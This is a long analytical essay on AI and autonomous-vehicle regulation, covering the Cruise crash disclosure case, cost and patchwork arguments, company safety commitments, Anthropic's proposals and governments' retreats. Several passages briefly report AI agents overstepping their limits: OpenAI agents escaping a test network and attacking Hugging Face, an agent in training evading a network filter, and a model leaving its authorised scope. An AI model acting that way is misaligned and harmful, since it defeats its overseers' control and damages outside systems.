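On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

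The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video of the crash only up to the first stop and had not mentioned that the car then moved with the woman underneath it. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play officials the full video, but that the internet connection was poor in some meetings. It also found that staff had decided not to say themselves that the car had dragged the woman.

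Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days. It later paid US$1.5 million for submitting incomplete crash reports to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a US$500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month, after spending more than US$10 billion on Cruise.

An opponent of regulation could argue that alarm over one crash, which a human driver had started, destroyed a company whose cars might eventually have saved lives. But Cruise's permit depended on the DMV being able to believe what the company told it. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, the DMV might still have suspended the permit while engineers fixed the software, but Cruise would have been in a much better position to ask for it back.

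Critics of this view conclude that harms nobody answers for can themselves slow adoption. The Cruise case supports this for Cruise itself, but it is weaker evidence about the whole industry, because Waymo kept its permits and later expanded into many more cities.

Compulsory reporting also helped Waymo. Its safety claims are credible largely because federal rules require every operator to report its crashes, including minor ones, so outsiders can check the company's numbers against a public record. Without those rules, the strongest evidence for allowing more driverless cars would be a company's unverified claims.

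### Where nobody knows the human error rate

Supporters of the opportunity-cost argument often extend it from cars to AI in general. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed Vance's shift away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. But the result for driving depends on *h* and *a*, and nobody has measured these nearly as well for most other uses of AI. A benefits office seldom knows how many of its clerks' decisions are wrong. AI agents have no unit of use equivalent to a mile driven, and no law requires developers to report every minor incident affecting other people's computers.

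The same formula can favour delay. Each week that Australia delayed the full-scale launch of Robodebt would have prevented 20,000 letters from going out, many of them to people who owed nothing. Those people gained nothing from the program, whereas a safer car protects its passengers and the people around it.

Delay can still do harm outside transport. A scan-reading program that finds cancers doctors miss would save lives sooner if hospitals adopted it sooner. The argument holds for any system that somebody has compared with the people it would replace, in the conditions where it will be used. A developer's own tests are a poor substitute for that comparison, as Epic's sepsis warning showed when it missed two-thirds of cases in use.

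### What rules cost small firms

Complying with a rule often costs a small firm almost as much as a large one. A required report that costs US$1 million to prepare would take half the revenue of a company with US$2 million in revenue, but 0.2% for a company with US$500 million. In Paris, Vance said small firms faced endless legal costs under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. He also suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company.

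The best evidence for this argument comes from the GDPR. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied millions of apps in Google's store and found that about a third left the market after the law took effect, while launches of new apps fell by half. The study measures the choice users lost but not the value of any privacy they gained. Some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data that their users would have preferred to keep private.

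The GDPR covers almost any business that handles personal data, so the finding applies less well to laws about only the most capable models. A bill proposed in Utah in 2026 applied only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than a start-up can afford. It put the heaviest duties on those earning at least US$500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). These thresholds remove most of the objection that rules burden small firms.

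The objection is stronger against rules for deployers. A shop with ten employees that uses a program to sort job applications may have to assess it for bias, though it can't see how the program works and has no lawyer. The argument depends heavily on how much such rules cost in practice, and there are few good measurements of this.

### Conflicting state laws

Because Congress has passed no general law on AI, American states have written their own. Opponents call the result a patchwork and say developers cannot be expected to follow 50 sets of rules. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill there and considered it unfixable. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

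Laws can differ without conflicting. The Utah bill would have given developers 15 days to report a safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. A developer could obey both by reporting within 72 hours. It would still have to file twice, learn two sets of definitions and pay lawyers to keep up with both, and this work grows with each state that passes its own law. It would be worse if one state required a hiring program to adjust its scores to reduce racial disparities and another prohibited the adjustment, because the laws would then conflict and no single version of the program could be legal in both states.

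Waymo's expansion is some evidence that companies can cope with different state rules for driverless cars. Its taxis operate in several states, and it was adding cities throughout 2026. But its response to California's ban supports the other side, because one state's regulator in effect ended freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas as well. Supporters of a single national law worry that the strictest large state will decide for everyone in this way. In this case, the evidence from California was also useful to the other states, because their construction workers faced the same software.

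The argument also divides Vance's party. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, four months after the White House letter. He was among 203 lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June opposing a three-year federal freeze on state AI laws. His victory shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, though one election doesn't show what voters thought of the bill.

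A national law would remove most of the duplication. It might also weaken protection, depending on what replaced the state rules. The patchwork argument therefore supports having one set of rules, but has little bearing on how strict they should be.

### Rivalry with China

People who hold this view fear that rules will slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on, leaving an authoritarian government with the most capable systems. Vance told the summit that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, according to a transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He also promised to protect American AI. The worry had become more concrete three weeks earlier, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with the leading American ones.

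DeepSeek's success shows that the competition is close, but the company caught up when American developers had very few safety rules to follow, so its success does not show that such rules would decide the outcome. Since August 2023, China has itself required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many chatbots to the public. Those reviews are largely about political content and may not slow research much, but they make it harder to claim that a country requiring any check before release will fall behind.

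The length of the delay also matters. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a law delays the release of each new model by 30 days for testing. The lead falls to five months and stays there, because developers can work on the next model while officials test the last one. The lead would disappear only if the review took longer than the lead or slowed research on the next model. Supporters of the argument rarely estimate how long a review would take or how much it would slow research.

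The rivalry can even be a reason to regulate. A rival that steals a finished model avoids the cost of developing it, so Vance's warning about theft supports a law requiring developers to secure their models. The weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents out of its test network might also have been useful to a foreign intelligence service.

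## How technology companies came to acknowledge the risk

AI companies have taken both sides in this dispute. At the Senate hearing in May 2025 where Ted Cruz warned against European-style approval, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". Sixteen months later, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Other developers have changed position just as sharply, in both directions.

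### Principles, 2016 to 2018

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to study AI's effects and agree on good practice. Its members pledged to work towards robust and secure AI and to oppose uses that violate human rights. AI was spreading quickly through their products and worrying the public, but no scandal had forced them to act. Members faced no penalty for ignoring their pledges. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

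Google wrote its AI principles in response to employee protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its principles on 7 June. It promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that break international norms, and said its AI would be accountable to people and under appropriate human control. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, it also promised to proceed only where the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.

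These promises covered both supervision and accountability, but Google alone judged whether it was keeping them and could rewrite them at any time. In 2019 it appointed an outside council to advise on the principles, then dissolved it nine days later after staff objected to some of the members. The employees had come closest to being a forum in Bovens's sense, because they could question the company and penalise it by leaving.

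### Promises to governments, 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought AI to the attention of legislators. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Later that month he and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

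In July 2023, the White House settled for eight voluntary commitments from seven companies. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it excluded products already in use.

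At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a stricter commitment to publish the level of risk each considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. Anthropic already had such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, and METR later counted 12 companies with one. No government could penalise a company for breaking its policy.

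Several of the same companies opposed binding rules. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the models that cost the most to train. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

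#### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if documents it had made public by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

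The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple scored 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers doubt that extra time explains the gap. They suggest that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better.

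The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many passed only because they made no such models. They averaged 34% on schemes for outsiders to report flaws. They did worst on securing model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and none scored full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and its company scores fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

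A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. The companies had promised to publish information in only one of the commitments. But the scoring was generous when a company's actions conflicted. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The audit has no measurement from before the commitments, so it cannot show whether they changed anything.

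A high score is evidence that a company has documented procedures, but those procedures may still fail. OpenAI had the highest score, and its agents attacked Hugging Face about 18 months after the period the audit covered. In summer 2025, a panel of outside experts graded seven developers on broader criteria for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and none got better than a C+. The institute also campaigns on AI, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

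### The retreat of 2025 and early 2026

Google and OpenAI weakened their promises about AI in early 2025, as the US government, which had asked for such promises, lost interest in them. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January. On 4 February Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance, and two of its executives explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Vance gave his speech in Paris a week later. In April OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

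In September 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, a narrower successor to California's failed bill. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quotes the company as saying that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The law mostly made compulsory what Anthropic already did, so the company gave up little by supporting it.

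In February 2026 Anthropic changed its best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that, under the new version, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

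A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals don't, the public still gets a dangerous model, made by a company that may be less careful. But close rivals also tempt a company to cut corners, so a promise that lapses when rivals are close won't protect the public when it needs protection most. The episode suggests that a single company in a competitive market cannot keep an expensive promise for long, even if it made the promise sincerely.

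In the same month Anthropic kept to another restriction, refusing to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by banning it from the Pentagon.

### The reversal after July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led AI developers to pause some of their training and testing within weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

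OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company halted all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These pauses delayed valuable products, but each company decided for itself when to start and end them.

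Some of the companies' employees wanted a more lasting arrangement. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, did not commit any company to anything, but it asked for government support for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which quotes the letter, interprets this as controlling when developers in a country, or across the world, build AI systems above a given level of ability.

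#### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted the phrase on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over "the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

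He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

The essay proposes three steps. Each frontier developer would give a permanent team of outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check whether the developer follows its own safety rules. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help to do this, partly because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

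Anthropic committed only to the plan's first step. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, neither man endorsed the whole plan.

OpenAI had already begun asking for legislation. In June it published a blueprint for a federal framework that included evaluations for severe risks and external audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) judged that the blueprint was a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites, although it read like a list of obligations. Reuters reported that on 9 September OpenAI called for the national safety rules to be mandatory.

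#### A two-week speed limit

Evaluators from METR began work at Anthropic in the autumn. In November they reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The public therefore learned something about the pace of development from outside the company.

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and thresholds for pacing the frontier. The speed limit would bar developers from using a much more capable new model to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait.

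Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a developer needs 120 days for each new generation and uses each model immediately to build the next. If all progress stopped during the wait, a 14-day delay would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a 60- to 90-day delay would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model. Anthropic's limit is therefore a trial of the idea and by itself slows development very little.

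The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* notes that Amodei presented these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

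### Anthropic's draft bill

Between the two essays, on 16 October, Politico published details of a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than US$1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. As CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains, the procedure has several stages:

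1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on what they find.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds reports it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency may do so.

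The bill would also require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, it would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic had supported much the same duties in California a year earlier.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that under the bill the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people, and that harms such as AI-powered fraud would not count. Robodebt wrongly demanded A$1.763 billion, around the size of the bill's damage threshold, but its harm came from none of the three sources the bill lists. Knight Capital lost less than half the threshold. The draft bill covers catastrophes caused by the most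 capable models and would not help a household if a simpler program stopped its payments.

It might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face either. The known damage was far below US$1 billion, so the department would have had to convince a judge that something much worse was imminent. Some critics also thought that Anthropic had put its own interests ahead of safety. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi argued that the company seemed to fear enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone.

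Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and its rules on auditors' access better than those of the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in the House of Representatives that summer. But he considered the draft weaker overall, mainly because it gave officials little power to write detailed rules or order an emergency shutdown. He added that limiting these powers might make sense for anyone who did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic had reason to distrust it. CNA reports that in June the US government had forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

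Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement that appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the thresholds came from California law and would not excuse companies from liability for smaller harms. He defended the court's role as a guard against abuse, and said that Anthropic would revise the section on state law and reconsider the thresholds. He added that a judge could halt a model's internal use, and that developers would have to report any model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems. If he is right, OpenAI would at least have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, even if nobody could have halted the model.

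Six weeks later Amodei took a stronger position on the main points of dispute. According to Diario TI, his November essay, which is only an outline, would let regulators block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, and would let states go further than federal law. It leaves an agency to set the capability thresholds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports that the proposal still fell short for critics such as Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

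### Conviction, cost or advantage

If companies warn about AI out of conviction, their leaders should give the same warnings whether they are ahead or behind, and accept losses as a result. Amodei has a fairly consistent record. He helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, before Anthropic existed. Ojha observes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and continued to do so after Anthropic took the lead. Anthropic also lost its Pentagon business because it would not drop certain limits, and says it delayed its next model though no incident had forced it to.

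Executives' beliefs don't explain well what the companies did as a group. Beliefs may determine what an executive would like to do, but competition seems to have had more influence over what the company promised. Google changed its view of weapons when the political climate changed. Altman asked for licensing in 2023 and rejected prior approval in 2025, and OpenAI wanted mandatory rules in 2026. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause while its leaders were still describing the danger as serious.

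A second explanation is that companies act when a danger starts to hurt their own interests. If so, they should respond to employees, customers, courts and regulators more than to evidence of danger alone. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the clearest example. Its staff had more than six weeks of warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company paused training only after outsiders knew about the attack. Similarly, Google gave up the Project Maven contract when its engineers protested and resigned.

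This explanation fits Anthropic's November measures less well, since they went further than any authority required. But a company can act early to avoid trouble it foresees, and by then several states were suing OpenAI to stop it from testing advanced models.

Many critics prefer a third explanation, that the warnings are good for business. Warnings might make a product seem very powerful, or lead to rules that favour the company that helped write them. If this explanation is right, a company would issue stronger warnings before seeking investors, and would propose rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

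The timing in September made people suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says the essay could be read as a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he takes Amodei at his word. *Mother Jones* reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

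A general slowdown could also favour the leader. If a rival needs four months to reach the leader's present level and an agreement halves everyone's speed, the rival will need eight. The leader's product is then the best on the market for twice as long.

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and "regulatory capture", or bending rules to suit the companies they govern. He replies that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He has also pointed out that the state laws Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies unlikely to build frontier models. But Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them extra costs.

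Later events don't fit well with the claim that the warnings were advertising for the share sale. If they had been, they should have become quieter after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Instead, eleven days later, Amodei published more specific demands and disclosed that the next model would be late. There is better evidence that Anthropic sought a regulatory advantage, because the October draft would have replaced stricter state rules and protected the company from another sudden order to suspend its models. The draft is therefore some evidence that a company can sincerely want regulation and still try to shape it to suit itself.

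Companies' exposure to costs best explains when they changed their positions. Anthropic usually went further than its rivals, partly out of conviction, and self-interest partly explains the terms it proposed.

### What companies tell their investors

Public statements are an imperfect test of these explanations, because a company that publishes an essay has no legal duty to say what it leaves out. American securities law, by contrast, requires a listed company to disclose its *material* risks in filings to investors. These are the risks a reasonable investor would consider important, and the company may be liable if it misleads investors about them. If harm to other people eventually leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales for the company, it should appear in these filings.

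Allmendinger and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of them. They sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security flaws. For each incident, they checked whether the company that provided or deployed the system had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it afterwards disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

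In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already mentioned that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings mentioned no risk of that type before or afterwards.

The company never disclosed the type of risk in 950, or 50%, of the 1,901 incidents with suitable filings. It disclosed the type both before and after the incident in 44.5% of cases, and only afterwards in 5.2%. In the remaining seven cases, it removed an earlier disclosure.

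The undisclosed share varied greatly with the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Undisclosed in earlier incidents | Undisclosed in later incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, errors and security flaws | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean a group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Disinformation, surveillance, damage to public information and concentration of power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |
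| All incidents | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |

Over the whole period, companies failed to disclose the relevant risk in 98% of incidents in the third row, which the researchers call social system harms. This category differs from harm to society as a whole, which comes from a separate sorting of incidents by victim. Companies failed to disclose the risk in 78% of incidents that harmed society, compared with 41% of those that harmed individuals or organisations.

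The fall from 68% to 26% came mainly from a rise in disclosed incidents, from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to 70 in early 2026. The number of undisclosed incidents stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter. Companies also seemed to learn little from their own failures. When an incident involved a type of risk they had not disclosed, they added it to their disclosures afterwards in only 9% of cases. Disclosure of many risks rose at about the same time after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that companies were responding to a common change in attention or legal advice.

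#### How far to trust the figures

Language models did most of the classification. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and every passage that mentioned AI, supporting each label with a quotation, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked samples. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Opus and a human coder scored 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings. The human checks are more reassuring than Sonnet's, because two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Ghanem warns of a similar problem when software checks other software.

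The definition of a match matters more. A vague sentence about AI counts as disclosure if it mentions the right type of risk, so more incidents would count as undisclosed under a stricter test. The undisclosed share falls from 50% to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts as disclosure.

The sample also leaves out much of the industry. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC, and five companies account for 76% of those the researchers could match. The sample excludes OpenAI, which was privately owned, although the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The 50% figure therefore applies to large listed companies and is not evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic knew or admitted.

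The results mostly support the explanation based on cost. Tesla, for which accidents involving driver-assistance software are an obvious financial danger, had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents. For online scams, companies failed to disclose the risk in 42% of cases, which the researchers suggest is partly because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. But securities filings exist to inform investors, so it is unsurprising that they describe risks to investors. The study also has no data on what each incident cost the company, so it cannot show whether undisclosed incidents cost nothing or companies left out real costs.

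Anthropic's stock market listing will let researchers compare its risk disclosures more directly with Amodei's essays. Its annual reports must now describe its material risks, under the same liability as other listed companies' reports.

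## How governments came to acknowledge the risk

Securities law protects investors in listed companies, but governments were slower to write rules that protect everyone else from AI systems. They have revoked, rewritten or postponed several of those rules within about two years of making them.

### Reports and principles, 2016 to 2019

In October 2016 Barack Obama's White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report recognised that automated decisions could be unfair and hard to explain, for example in criminal justice. It advised agencies to start from their existing rules and look for gaps, and it gave worries about superintelligent AI little weight in current policy.

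In the same year, the EU adopted Article 22 of the GDPR, a binding rule that took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

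Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies if the benefits office's program stops a payment by itself. If a clerk approves each stop after a two-second glance, the office may claim that a person decided. European regulators have said that token human involvement doesn't count. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited that defence further. It ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

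The OECD's principles of May 2019 state that those who develop or operate AI systems should be accountable for whether the systems work properly. The principles are not binding, but the G20, which includes China and the United States, endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. In 2024 the OECD addressed supervision more clearly, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

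### Law and summits, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. It bans a few practices and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that help decide who gets public benefits, a job or a loan. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The deployer must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

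The EU AI Act may still not cover some of the simplest cases. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote, so a system like Robodebt could fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR, an older law, covers automated processing of any kind and might give a household affected by such a system more protection.

Legislators were still negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared, and they added duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall these models, and to fine those that refuse. But the Act generally does not cover research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and the worst incidents of July 2026 occurred during such work.

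In the United States, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers to tell the government when they trained very large models and what their safety tests found. Congress had not passed a law on the subject, so a president could end the requirement at any time.

Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set limits on the risk they would accept, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Neither summit created a body that could penalise companies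 or governments for breaking their promises.

### The retreat of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the new policy as an effort to win a global race, particularly against China, by removing obstacles to innovation.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and New Delhi's a year later was called the AI Impact Summit. China signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes kept testing models, so the new names exaggerate the change, but they show that ministers wanted to avoid the word "safety".

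The administration and its allies also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that a president has no power to abolish state laws.

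Some states weakened their own laws. Colorado passed a broad act on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. The replacement relies mainly on notifying the people affected, and EPIC says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

Europe retreated by delaying the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Most of these duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Negotiators were still discussing new dates 97 days before that deadline, according to the newsletter The Framework (2026). The *National Law Review* reported that the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Systems used in areas such as benefits and hiring now have until 2 December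 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

The delay had a practical justification, since a company can hardly follow a standard that does not exist. But if a high-risk program wrongly stops a household's payments, that household must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so legislators were still acting against some harms from AI.

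### Three state laws on frontier models

Meanwhile, American states passed the country's first laws aimed at the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine a developer up to US$1 million for a violation, but the law does not give it the power to halt a model.

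An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's wording, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The final law has no such bar, but it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

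Illinois followed in spring 2026 with SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that opponents of regulation helped bring this about by blocking federal action for a year. The states acted instead, and companies then had more state rules to follow.

### How Washington suspended Anthropic's models

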